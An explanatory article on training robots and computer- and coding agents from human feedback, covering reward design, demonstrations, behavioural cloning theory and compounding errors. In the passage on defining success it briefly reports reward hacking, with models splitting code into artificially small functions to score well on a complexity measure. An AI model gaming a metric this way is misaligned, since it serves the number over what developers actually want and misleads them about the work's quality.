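# Training agents that act in the real world from human feedback: methods, labour costs and failures

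## What human feedback means for an agent that acts

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Robots, self-driving cars and programs that operate a computer for someone are all agents. Developers train many of them from human feedback. People show the agent what to do, take over when it goes wrong, judge its attempts, or use it while the developer records what they keep and what they undo. The idea is best known from chatbots, where people rate answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Agents raise further problems, mostly because their actions have lasting effects.

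Two examples show the range of agents trained from human feedback. The first is a laundry-folding robot from the company Physical Intelligence, described in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). It has two jointed arms with a gripper on each, and three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist. It has 200 seconds to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, flatten it, fold it and stack it in a corner of the table.

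The other agent is Composer, a model inside the code editor Cursor that works directly on a user's files. In a demonstration that AI Engineer summarises, it investigated a reported problem in an open-source project by searching the code, reading files, running commands and making edits, while keeping a to-do list.

### Basic terms

At each moment the agent receives an observation and responds with an action. The robot receives the three camera images and the positions of its joints and grippers. The coding agent receives the user's request, the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run. The robot's actions are joint positions, which it sends 50 times a second, so a single shirt can take up to 10,000 actions. The coding agent's actions are larger, such as reading one file or making one edit.

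The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. It is written π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. In the newest robots, the policy is usually a vision-language-action model, a large model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. A trajectory records one attempt at a task as a sequence of observations and actions.

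Reward is a number attached to each step of a trajectory, and the sum of those numbers is the return. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial, making actions that lead to higher reward more likely. Its goal is the policy with the highest expected return. Amin and colleagues give a reward of −1 for every step except the last, which gets 0 if the attempt succeeds and a large negative reward if it fails. A successful fold that takes two minutes, or 6,000 steps, therefore has a return of about −6,000, and one that takes three minutes has a return of about −9,000. Training on this reward favours fast folds as well as successful ones.

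The same numbers can be used to credit single actions. An action's advantage is how much better its expected outcome is than that of the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. Suppose the policy usually needs another 3,000 steps from a half-flattened shirt. If a particular grasp reduces the expected total to 2,800, including the grasp's own steps, it has an advantage of 200.

### Why the reward is hard to write down

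The formula above leaves people to define "success", which is the hard part. Engineers have also tried to write down a definition, and folding is an example of how that turns out.

The first round of the LeHome Challenge 2026, a garment-folding contest, took place in simulation and used a geometric definition of a folded garment. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes the rule, which is based on points marked on each garment. Certain pairs of points, such as those on the two sleeves, must end up within a given distance of each other, and other pairs must stay more than a given distance apart. A top has to meet five such conditions and a pair of trousers four. This rule was good enough to rank 62 teams, and Larchenko's entry came first by passing it on 79.63% of attempts.

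The rule was less useful for training. It scores an attempt only at the end, so correct early moves receive almost no reward. Larchenko split the reward across checkpoints so that part of it came sooner, but a garment could pass a checkpoint while the rest of the cloth lay in a state that made success unlikely. Larchenko therefore took the partial reward back whenever the attempt failed. A fold that barely passed also scored the same as a tight one, so Larchenko added a bonus for the tightest fifth of the successes.

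A rule of this kind cannot capture some other requirements at all. The distances between points on a folded shirt are the same whether the collar faces up or down, but people care which way it faces, and Amin and colleagues ran a separate experiment just to get the collar facing up. The distances are also harder to measure on a real table, where cameras mostly show the top layer of cloth, than in a simulator, which holds the exact position of every marked point. A jury scored the contest's final, which used physical robots in Vienna, and gave points for partial success.

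An engineer can also penalise specific mistakes. The laundry reward in *ALOE* (2026), a paper on improving robot policies after their initial training, penalises the robot for closing its gripper on nothing, grasping several layers at once, shaking the garment repeatedly, folding before flattening, flattening again midway, hitting the table and running out of time. These penalties seem to come from failures seen in the laboratory, and there is no reason to think the list is complete. Success still requires the clothes to be "neatly folded", which somebody has to judge.

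Elapsed time is a poor substitute for human judgements of progress, because a shirt isn't necessarily half done when half the recording has passed. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that some shirts take much longer to flatten than others, so scoring by time could give the same fully flattened shirt a progress score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The team instead had people watch the videos and mark where each stage began and ended.

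Shirts are one example of a wider problem. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note that success is hard to define and measure in many applications, and that adding intermediate rewards tends to reward behaviour that merely accompanies success. In the extreme form, called reward hacking, an agent earns high reward through behaviour that the people who set the reward did not want. For example, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe models that split code into artificially small functions to score well on a complexity measure.

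### Five kinds of feedback

Kaufmann and colleagues sort feedback into eleven classes, some of them rare. For agents that act, five kinds do most of the work.

- A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces by doing the task, as an example to copy. It supplies a good action for every step, but only in situations that a competent person gets into, and it leaves out which details of the motion mattered.
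- A correction is a person taking over, or redirecting the agent, while it is attempting a task. It supplies a way out of a mistake that the agent really makes, and leaves out most of what would turn an adequate attempt into a fast or tidy one.
- A comparison is a person's judgement of which of two trajectories is better. It can express a quality that nobody is able to define or perform, but it leaves out by how much one attempt was better and whether either was any good.
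- An outcome label is a person's verdict on a whole attempt, such as success, failure or a quality score. It settles whether the desired result came about, and leaves open which of several thousand actions was responsible.
- A usage signal is feedback inferred from what users do, such as keeping or undoing the agent's work. It comes from real tasks and asks nothing extra of anyone, but it leaves out the reason, and a user may undo a perfectly good edit because the plan has changed.

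Demonstrations and corrections contain actions, so a policy can copy them directly. Behavioural cloning does this by training the policy with supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action. For robots, the examples have mostly come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot and the recording contains the robot's own motions. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, says the main benefit of teleoperation is that the examples closely match what the robot can physically do.

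Comparisons, outcome labels and usage signals are only judgements, and a developer has to turn them into a reward. Sometimes the developer uses a fixed formula, like the one that lowers the folding robot's reward for every step. Often the developer uses a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would score a piece of behaviour. To spare people the labelling, developers can use an automatic judge, a model that classifies attempts as successes or failures in a person's place.

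Kaufmann and colleagues give several reasons why an agent needs other kinds of feedback even when it has good demonstrations. Many different goals are consistent with the same demonstration, a learner that copies struggles to do better than the person it copies, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine. Corrections are not enough either. Amin and colleagues found that stepping in disrupts the robot's work, and that even expert operators' corrections vary in quality.

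In practice, developers combine several kinds of feedback. Amin and colleagues start with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots and tasks, add demonstrations of the particular task, and then let the robot attempt it. Each attempt receives a success label, and in some attempts an expert operator steps in to correct a mistake. In training, they mark every corrective action as good. They acknowledge that this is reasonable only if the experts always give good corrections, an assumption slightly at odds with their own remark about uneven quality.

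### What acting adds

Developers training a chatbot can treat a whole answer as a single action. The model replies to a prompt, someone scores the reply, and the next prompt is unrelated. Real conversations run over several turns, so chatbots and agents differ in degree, but for a robot or a coding agent, most of the task comes after the first step.

When an agent makes an error, it changes the situation it must act in next. A robot that picks up two layers of cloth instead of one soon faces a crumpled heap that no demonstrator ever produced. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations the agent was trained on and those it meets, caused here by the agent's own action. The shift makes further errors more likely, so small errors can grow.

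Some actions cannot be undone, such as spilling coffee or deleting files that have no backup. In simulation, Larchenko could save the exact state of the cloth when a promising fold went wrong and restore it later for another try, which is impossible with a real shirt. This is less of a problem for coding agents, because a developer can let the agent work on a copy of the project. Jackson and colleagues consider code much easier to simulate faithfully than robotics, but they find it hard to simulate the user, who may change the request halfway or object to an edit that works.

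Trials also take a long time. A hundred attempts at 200 seconds each take more than five and a half hours on one robot. In Larchenko's system, a simulated attempt took about 30 seconds and each machine ran several at once, but simulation speed was still the bottleneck.

After a physical robot attempts a task, someone has to reset the scene. In *ALOE*'s laundry task, a person returns the clothes to their box in a random arrangement so that the robot can start again. A person may need only a glance to label the outcome, but each attempt can take several minutes of machine time and some tidying up.

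Chatbots also had a head start because they could be trained on text that people had already written for other purposes. Potter puts the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and notes that there is no comparable public collection of robot recordings. Each hour of teleoperation requires a robot and a person at the controls.

### From ALVINN to current systems

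Histories of the field tend to begin with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained the first version, presented in 1988, on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, and *ALVINN* mentions learning from a human driver as a hope for later. By 1990 he was training the network on human driving. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, it learned to predict the driver's steering direction from the camera image, and about five minutes of driving were enough to train it for a road. Good drivers stay in the middle of the road, so the training data had no examples of how to return there, a problem Pomerleau had foreseen in the first paper. He therefore used software to shift and rotate each image into 14 extra views, as if the van had strayed, and adjusted the steering to match.

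Other researchers had people supply the reward, and Kaufmann and colleagues list such work from as early as 2001. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a person watch an agent play Tetris and send it positive or negative signals. The agent learned to predict those signals and chose the action with the highest predicted signal. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best agents trained without a person. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) gave a practical reason for this approach: failed trials cost money in domains such as autonomous driving.

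Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed ALVINN's problem in general form with a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner acts, and an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches. These examples join all the earlier ones, and the policy trains again on the whole collection. They tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. The robot corrections that Amin and colleagues use descend from this method.

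Two groups independently introduced learning from comparisons that same year, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. Most later work follows the 2017 version by Christiano and colleagues, who asked people to choose between short clips of behaviour and trained a reward model on the choices.

Current systems combine these pieces with very large models. In November 2025, Amin and colleagues reported that adding the robot's own attempts and human corrections to the demonstrations roughly halved the failure rate on some of their hardest tasks, and that the robot then made espresso for 13 hours straight. Large models now also operate ordinary software by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes, or work directly on code, as Cursor's Composer does. In March 2026, by Daily Dose of DS's dating, Cursor described training Composer on its users' reactions and releasing a new version as often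 as every five hours.

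## Recording demonstrations

Before an agent can copy people, a team has to record them doing the task. An ideal recording would contain everything the agent will later observe and, for each moment, an action the agent could carry out.

### Four recording methods

For robots, teleoperation comes closest to that ideal. In a common setup, the operator moves a "leader" arm by hand and a second arm, the "follower", copies it. For *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) recorded 225 demonstrations this way on an SO-101, a small arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The task was to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. Each recording contains two camera views and the arm's joint positions, captured 30 times a second. The trained policies receive the same images and joint positions and output target positions for the same joints, so the recorded actions need no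 conversion.

Cowling's recordings have no touch data, and they include unintended pauses. The operator typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving, and these pauses made up 17.4% of all the frames. Diffusion Policy, one of the four policies in the study, hardly ever started moving until Cowling cut the pauses.

A person can record demonstrations without a robot by doing the task with a hand-held gripper, while software works out the gripper's path from camera images. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, used a design called the Universal Manipulation Interface, which is cheap and easy to carry from room to room. The recordings show how the gripper moves but include no joint positions, because there is no arm. A person can presumably also reach in ways that the robot's arm cannot. The tracking software works poorly in places with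 few visual details. At least 98% of the recordings Lin and colleagues made in a single place were usable, but only 87% to 89% of those they made across 32 places with one object were.

People wearing a head-mounted camera can demonstrate tasks with their own hands. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used Apple Vision Pro headsets, which track every joint of each hand, to record 829 hours of 194 tabletop tasks such as tying shoelaces. With an ordinary camera, software has to estimate the hand positions from the video afterwards, which is less accurate. Either way, the recording contains no robot joint positions, so someone has to convert the human hand's movements into movements for a robot hand. Touch data is usually missing too, though *Ego2Real* (2026) uses first-person demonstrations that include it.

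Computer-using agents avoid the problem of different bodies, because they can click the same buttons as a person. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a recorder that runs in the background on the demonstrator's own computer. It saves mouse and keyboard signals, a video of the screen, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of what is on the screen.

None of these recordings contains the person's reasons for acting. For computer use, this turned out to be a serious gap.

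### Turning a screen recording into examples

Wang and colleagues used their recorder to build AgentNet, a dataset of 22,625 computer tasks averaging 18.6 steps. They recruited people through crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies, and gave them a list of about 200 applications and websites. They asked for tasks of more than 15 steps, rejected any with fewer than five, and checked every task by hand.

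A single task can produce thousands of raw mouse and keyboard signals, so fixed rules first compress them into actions. The rules merge consecutive key presses into one piece of typed text, Ctrl and C into one keyboard shortcut, and a run of scrolling into one scroll. They keep only the start and end positions of mouse movements.

The pipeline then pairs each action with a screenshot from when the person chose it. To find this frame, it goes back to the point where the mouse started moving and searches backwards from there for the last visibly different frame. It avoids the frame just before a click because the pointer is often already on the button by then, and a model trained on such frames could learn to click wherever the pointer is instead of finding the button. After the final action, the pipeline adds one more frame, paired with an action that ends the task, so that the agent has examples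 of stopping.

Going back to an earlier frame can also produce a bad one, such as one where a window is still loading. *UI-Mate* (2026), a Tencent report on a computer-using agent, describes substituting an earlier frame if the pointer or a highlighted button reveals the answer, and a later one if the screen had not finished loading. If neither is available, the team goes back to the source video. Because human recordings are expensive, they discard one only when they cannot repair it or when the recording tool has contaminated it.

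Demonstrators also make mistakes. Earlier projects had asked for flawless recordings, but Wang and colleagues thought this limited an agent's ability to notice and recover from its own errors. They kept recordings with mistakes and had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compare the screenshots before and after every step. If a step was wrong or redundant, the model explained why. They did not train the agent to imitate these steps, but used the explanations to help generate the written reasoning for later steps, where the demonstrator may have corrected the mistake.

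### Why the actions were not enough

Wang and colleagues first trained a model on only the pairs of screenshots and actions from about 27,000 recordings. The model completed 4.4% of the tasks in *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test with 369 tasks on real operating systems. A script checks the result of each task.

They then had Claude write the missing reasoning. For each step, Claude received the goal, the earlier steps, the person's action, and the screenshot with a red marker where the person had clicked. It wrote what had changed on the screen, whether there were earlier errors to correct, and what to do next. The success rate rose to 18.5% with this kind of reasoning added to about the same number of recordings.

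A likely explanation is that it is hard to tell from a click alone why someone made it. A person may open the File menu to save, print or export, and the click's coordinates are the same in each case. Written reasoning connects the click to the goal, and that connection can still apply in a program with a different layout.

Some of the gain may come from the general text and several earlier screenshots that the full recipe also included. A narrower experiment, on about 17,000 recordings, compared short reasoning with longer reasoning that reviews earlier steps. The longer reasoning raised success from 11.5% to 15.3%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better self-correction. The reasoning also seems to matter more in training than in use, since the finished agent still scored 16.9% when it stated only its next action, without writing out its thoughts.

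A model, not the demonstrator, wrote these reasons after seeing the action, so it could produce a sensible explanation for a click that the person made out of habit. *UI-Mate* also adds reasoning afterwards. It keeps the person's actions fixed and rejects any text that contradicts them or relies on information the agent would not have had.

The scores above date from 2025, and agents have improved much since. In October 2025, Wang and colleagues' largest model, trained on more data, scored 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test released that July. By 7 August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without coding tools and an agent that could also run code at 90.2%. People completed about 72% of the original tasks.

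A much harder successor to the test was released in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, it has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The paper *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports an average of more than 250 agent steps per task, compared with fewer than 30 in the original. AgentNet's demonstrations are far shorter than 250 steps.

### More places or more repeats

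A team that has the resources to record 1,600 demonstrations of a robot task could record them all at one table or 50 in each of 32 places. Lin and colleagues tested this trade-off by collecting more than 40,000 demonstrations and running more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

Their main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. In the central experiment, they recorded 120 demonstrations of each task in each of 32 places, using a different bottle or mouse in each place. They trained policies on subsets of these recordings and tested them in eight new places with new objects. Testers gave up to three points for each stage of the task, and the total was rescaled to a maximum of 1. To limit bias, they ran several policies from the same starting positions in random order.

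More places and objects kept helping. The shortfall from a perfect score followed an approximate power law,

1 − S = βN^α,

where S is the score, N is the number of place-object pairs, and α is negative. In a separate experiment that varied only the places, the benefit persisted when the total number of demonstrations stayed constant, which is the comparison that matters for a fixed budget.

The benefit of repeats levelled off much sooner, at about 50 demonstrations per pair. That came to about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations in total for 8, 16 and 32 pairs. Extra objects in the same place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference once there were 16. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend as many places as possible, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each.

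They tested this method on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90.0% of trials in new places. Much better performance would probably require far more labour. The fitted curve for the mouse task predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, or nearly 60,000 recordings at 50 demonstrations each. That prediction is untested and extrapolates from six data points. Lin and colleagues also expect tasks that need more dexterity to require more than 50 demonstrations per pair.

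Repeated demonstrations help more when the robot will stay in one place. Cowling used one arm and one task and varied only the number of demonstrations, from 12 to 200, though the balls' positions changed between them. ACT, a policy trained from scratch on these recordings, succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations and 37 of 40 after 100. π0.5, a vision-language-action model already trained on data from many robots, succeeded in 16 of 40 after 12 demonstrations and 28 of 40 after 25, then stayed near 70% with more demonstrations.

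Earlier training on other robots therefore made up for a shortage of demonstrations, but it did not give π0.5 a lasting lead. The plateau may not be a real limit, because Cowling trained each kind of policy for the same number of steps regardless of how much data it had, and π0.5 may have needed longer with the larger sets. Small tests are also noisy. When Cowling tested the same trained model twice, with ten attempts each time, the number of successes differed by two on average.

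Some evidence suggests that variety helps computer-using agents too. Wang and colleagues raised the score on OSWorld, which mostly uses Ubuntu, a version of Linux, from 9.8% to 18.5% by increasing the number of Ubuntu recordings from 7,000 to 10,000 and adding 17,000 from Windows and macOS. The recordings from other systems evidently did no harm, but the total almost quadrupled, so the gain could have come from variety, quantity or both.

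### What human video adds to robot training

Taking robots and operators to thousands of workplaces would be expensive, but people already work there and can wear cameras. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far video from people wearing cameras can replace robot demonstrations. It used 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops, repair workshops and other settings, covering 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks.

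To turn the video into actions, software tracks 21 points on each hand and converts them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 controllable joints. The arm's action is the wrist's movement relative to its starting position, which works for both people and robots. The model receives a placeholder where a robot's joint positions would normally go. When the team trained on wrist movements alone, without the finger data, robots often gripped tools too weakly or closed their hands too early.

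Training had three stages:

- The model first learned to predict people's wrist and hand movements from the large video collection.
- It then trained on a small matched set of 344 tabletop tasks, with about 30 human and five robot trajectories for each. The human demonstrators wore motion-capture gloves and wrist trackers, the same equipment that the robot's operators used, and the cameras had matching viewpoints. This set came to about 50 hours of human data and only four hours of robot data.
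- Finally, it trained on teleoperated demonstrations of the task it was to perform, usually 100 of them.

The test tasks included separating one card from a deck, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. On most of them, training on the human video without the matched set worked better than training on the matched set without the video. Using both gave the best results overall.

To measure the effect of quantity, Zheng and colleagues left out the matched set and varied the hours of video. The average task completion score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The model's error in predicting human movements in unseen videos fell steadily as well, following

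L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D),

where L is the error and D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. D presumably stands for thousands of hours. In either unit, each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. The fit is very close, though it rests on only five dataset sizes.

Zheng and colleagues also found that this prediction error closely tracked the robot's performance, which would let a team judge its data without running a robot. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that prediction error often did not match real performance. Zheng and colleagues compared versions of one model that differed only in the amount of video, so their result may not extend to choosing between different kinds of policy.

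The matched set mattered most when robot demonstrations were scarce. With one robot demonstration of folding a shirt, the fully trained model succeeded 88% of the time. With one demonstration for each of three water bottles, it unscrewed the caps 55% of the time. Models trained without the human video or without the matched set failed. However, the fully trained model also had 100 matched human recordings for the shirt and 100 for each bottle. The matched set included other folding tasks too, so the robot was adapting a familiar kind of movement to a new garment.

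## Training the agent to copy, and why small errors grow

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to use a set of demonstrations. It trains a policy to predict the recorded actions, in the same way that a program is trained to label photographs. A policy that predicts those actions well can still fail when it acts.

### The objective and one training step

The recordings supply pairs (o, a), each consisting of an observation and the action the demonstrator took. Training searches for the policy that gives those actions the highest total log-probability:

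maximise Σ log π(a | o), summed over all the pairs.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that language models learn to predict text with the same objective as behavior cloning.

Suppose the agent operates a computer. At each step, the training program draws a random batch of, say, 64 pairs. In one pair, the screen shows a completed form and the demonstrator clicked "Submit". The policy gives that click a probability of 0.2, so its loss on the pair is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The program calculates how a small change to each of the policy's parameters would alter the average loss on the batch, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Afterwards the click might have a probability of 0.21 and a loss of 1.56. The program repeats this process with new batches many thousands of times.

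Every pair counts as a separate example. Nothing in this procedure shows the policy what would have followed if it had clicked something else.

Robot actions are continuous quantities, such as joint angles, so there is no fixed list of options to choose from. One solution is to divide each joint's range into bins and treat each bin as a word, so that a language model can output actions. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) lists several vision-language-action models that work this way. Another solution is to predict the number directly and penalise the squared distance from the demonstrator's number, but this can fail badly when people do the task in more than one way.

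### Two good routes and a collision

Suppose a robot has to get past a post. Half the demonstrators steer 10 cm to the left of it and half steer 10 cm to the right. If the policy predicts a single position m, its average squared error is

½(m + 10)² + ½(m − 10)² = m² + 100.

The error is lowest at m = 0, which leads straight into the post. Each safe route has an error of 200, twice that of the collision. More demonstrations would not help, because the average of the two routes would stay the same.

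A policy that outputs probabilities over bins can avoid this by giving half the probability to each side. Diffusion policies avoid it without bins. During training, software adds random noise of varying strength to the demonstrated actions, and the network learns to estimate the noise. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in several steps.

Flow matching is a similar method. It takes a random value z and a demonstrated action a, and mixes them as x = (1 − s)z + sa, where s runs from 0 to 1. The network takes x and s as input and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the random value to the action. To act, the policy starts at a random z and follows the predicted direction in small steps.

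Both methods still use squared error, but each run ends on one of the two routes rather than at their average. At the start, either route is possible, so the network's estimate is a compromise between them. Once the value has drifted to the right, it most likely came from a right-hand route, so the next estimate points further right. About half the runs finish on each side.

A policy that chooses a new action 50 times a second could still switch between left and right and stall in front of the post. Action chunks are meant to prevent this. The policy predicts the next k actions together from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy receives another. By then the robot is already on one side of the post, and the new observation shows which.

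This is the usual explanation for why these methods work, but recent evidence suggests it is mostly wrong. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that diffusion policies rarely produce several distinct strategies in practice, and theirs did not either. They also tested whether chunks help because they hold the robot to one plan. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, they trained a policy to predict 20 actions at a time, then ran it in two ways. In one, the robot executed several actions from each chunk. In the other, the policy computed a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. The delayed version did at least as well, even though it had no fixed plan to follow.

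Part of the reason seems to be that people react late. The demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what they had seen ten steps earlier. Lazzati and colleagues also found that a chunked policy benefits from learning to predict the same action from many different earlier moments, much as averaging several models makes a prediction more robust. The last benefit they identify is that chunks reduce compounding error, the main theoretical problem with cloning.

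### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total penalty from copying errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0, if it goes well, and 1. The policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator with probability e in the situations that the demonstrator encounters.

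*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The policy makes its first mistake at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1). In the worst case it never gets back on track, and it pays 1 for that step and every later one, which is T − t + 1 in total. The expected cost is therefore

Σ e(1 − e)^(t−1) (T − t + 1), for t from 1 to T.

This sum is at most e(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or eT(T + 1)/2, which is never more than T²e. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the original sum is about 4.9 and the T²e bound is 10.

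The bound is higher than the sum because it fixes only the average error rate, and the mistakes may all fall at the start. An average of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and none afterwards. One run in ten would then go wrong for all 100 steps, so the expected cost would be exactly 10. Ross and colleagues cite an example from the earlier paper in which the cost reaches T²e.

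They also prove a much better bound for a policy whose error rate is e in the situations it reaches itself. Suppose one wrong action can add at most u to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Now suppose the policy does the first t steps and the demonstrator does the rest. Giving the policy one more step matters only if the two would act differently there, which happens with average probability e and adds at most u. After T of these additions the policy is doing the whole task, so the total extra cost is at most uTe. With u = 1, e = 0.001 and T = 100, this is 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier bound.

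The error rate e has to be measured in the situations the learner reaches, which is why DAgger has an expert label those instead of relying on ordinary demonstrations. Mistakes also have to be recoverable. If a typical mistake is as bad as ten failed steps, u is 10 and the bound rises to 1. If a mistake ruins the task, as spilling the coffee would, u can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to T²e.

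These are worst-case figures that treat every departure from the demonstrator as equally bad. They are also uninformative for long tasks, because an agent can depart from the demonstrator at most T times in T steps, and T²e exceeds T once T is greater than 1/e. At e = 0.001, this happens after 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds of work for the laundry robot.

### When cloning avoids the quadratic cost

The T²e bound assumes the error rate, e, is known, but a team planning its recordings needs to know how many demonstrations to make. In the older analysis, e is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations do not make it fall any faster. To keep T²e constant, n must therefore grow in proportion to T², so a task twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations.

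Foster and colleagues proved that when runs are twice as long, twice as many demonstrations can be enough to keep the cost the same. If p is the probability that the policy and the demonstrator differ anywhere in a run of T steps, the cost is at most Tp. They show that training on log-probability reduces p to the order of log|Π|/n, however long the runs are, where |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose between and n is the number of demonstrations. The cost is therefore of the order of T log|Π|/n, which grows with T rather than T².

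This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic. If e is 0.001 and T is 100, p can be as high as 0.1, and Tp is again 10. The improvement is that it takes fewer demonstrations to make mistakes that rare.

The result holds only if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as almost all practical systems do. Foster and colleagues ran experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with experts trained by reinforcement learning. After they adjusted for the larger total reward of longer tasks, the policy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

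People do not act identically every time, however. Foster and colleagues show that when a demonstrator's actions vary at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² unless mistakes are recoverable in a particular sense. In the worst case, letting the learner consult the expert during training does not prevent this growth. Foster and colleagues still expect consultation to help in practice, for reasons their assumptions are too coarse to capture.

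### Why continuous actions are harder

All the results so far count an action as either right or wrong. If the demonstrator moved a robot arm's joint to 31.00 degrees and the policy moves it to 31.02, the action counts as wrong. By that standard the arm is always wrong, so e is 1 and the bounds are useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows this formally with a simple learning problem in which the typical distance from the right answer shrinks as 1/n, while the chance of an exact match remains zero.

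They therefore measure the size of the errors and how fast it grows with the number of steps, T. They construct problems in which the error when the policy runs is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error achievable on the demonstrator's own data, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

In these problems, the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, whether the system is left alone or controlled by the expert. But the demonstrations are consistent with two different systems, each with its own expert, so they cannot show which system the learner has to control. Corrections that stabilize one make the other unstable. No training algorithm avoids this problem if it learns only from the demonstrations and produces a "simple" policy, meaning one that responds smoothly to the current state alone, with any randomness distributed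 the same way in every state.

Chunked policies are not simple in this sense, because most of their actions depend on an older observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks stop the exponential growth of errors if the system is stable when left alone. While the robot carries out a chunk, the imperfect policy cannot react to its own errors and amplify them, and the system's natural stability has time to shrink them. The chunks can be fairly short, but the robot has to execute them, because predicting many actions and using only the first does not help.

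Many robot arms meet the stability condition, because the policy only sets a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. For a system that is unstable by itself, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no algorithm can reliably avoid exponential error growth using the expert's ordinary demonstrations, so the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues propose adding small random disturbances while the expert acts, and recording the action the expert intended. The data then includes examples of the expert recovering from being slightly off course. Pomerleau had created similar examples for ALVINN by shifting the camera images. Zhang and colleagues also keep some undisturbed demonstrations, because the disturbances pull the trajectories away from the expert's normal path.

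It is less clear how much compounding errors matter in practice. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports experiments on how many actions a robot should carry out before taking a new observation. Compounding errors strongly affected the best number only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations. Whether the expert's actions depended on more than the current state mattered more.

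The theoretical results are largely compatible. Ross and Bagnell show how much a given error rate can worsen an agent's performance. Foster and colleagues show how quickly demonstrations can reduce errors when the agent can match the demonstrator's actions exactly, and Simchowitz and colleagues describe what can happen when it can't. A computer-using agent that chooses between buttons is probably closer to the first situation, because a click a few pixels off still presses the button, while a robot arm is closer to the second.

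Rounding each of a robot's actions to the nearest bin adds its own error, so dividing movements into bins does not automatically make the problem easier. Cao and Xie prove that the resulting loss in performance grows only polynomially with the length of the task if the system is stable and the policy's action probabilities change smoothly from one state to the next.

### Cues that accompany the right action

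A policy can also predict the demonstrator's actions accurately by relying on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it, a problem called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving policies. One is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other is trained on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded braking accurately, but the first uses the light to do so. When the first policy drives, the light comes on only if the policy brakes, and the policy brakes only if the light is on, so it may never start braking for a pedestrian.

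*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes the example using probabilities. In the recordings, the probability of braking given that the light is on is close to 1. If someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would be no more likely to brake than usual. Cloning learns the first probability, although safe driving depends on the second.

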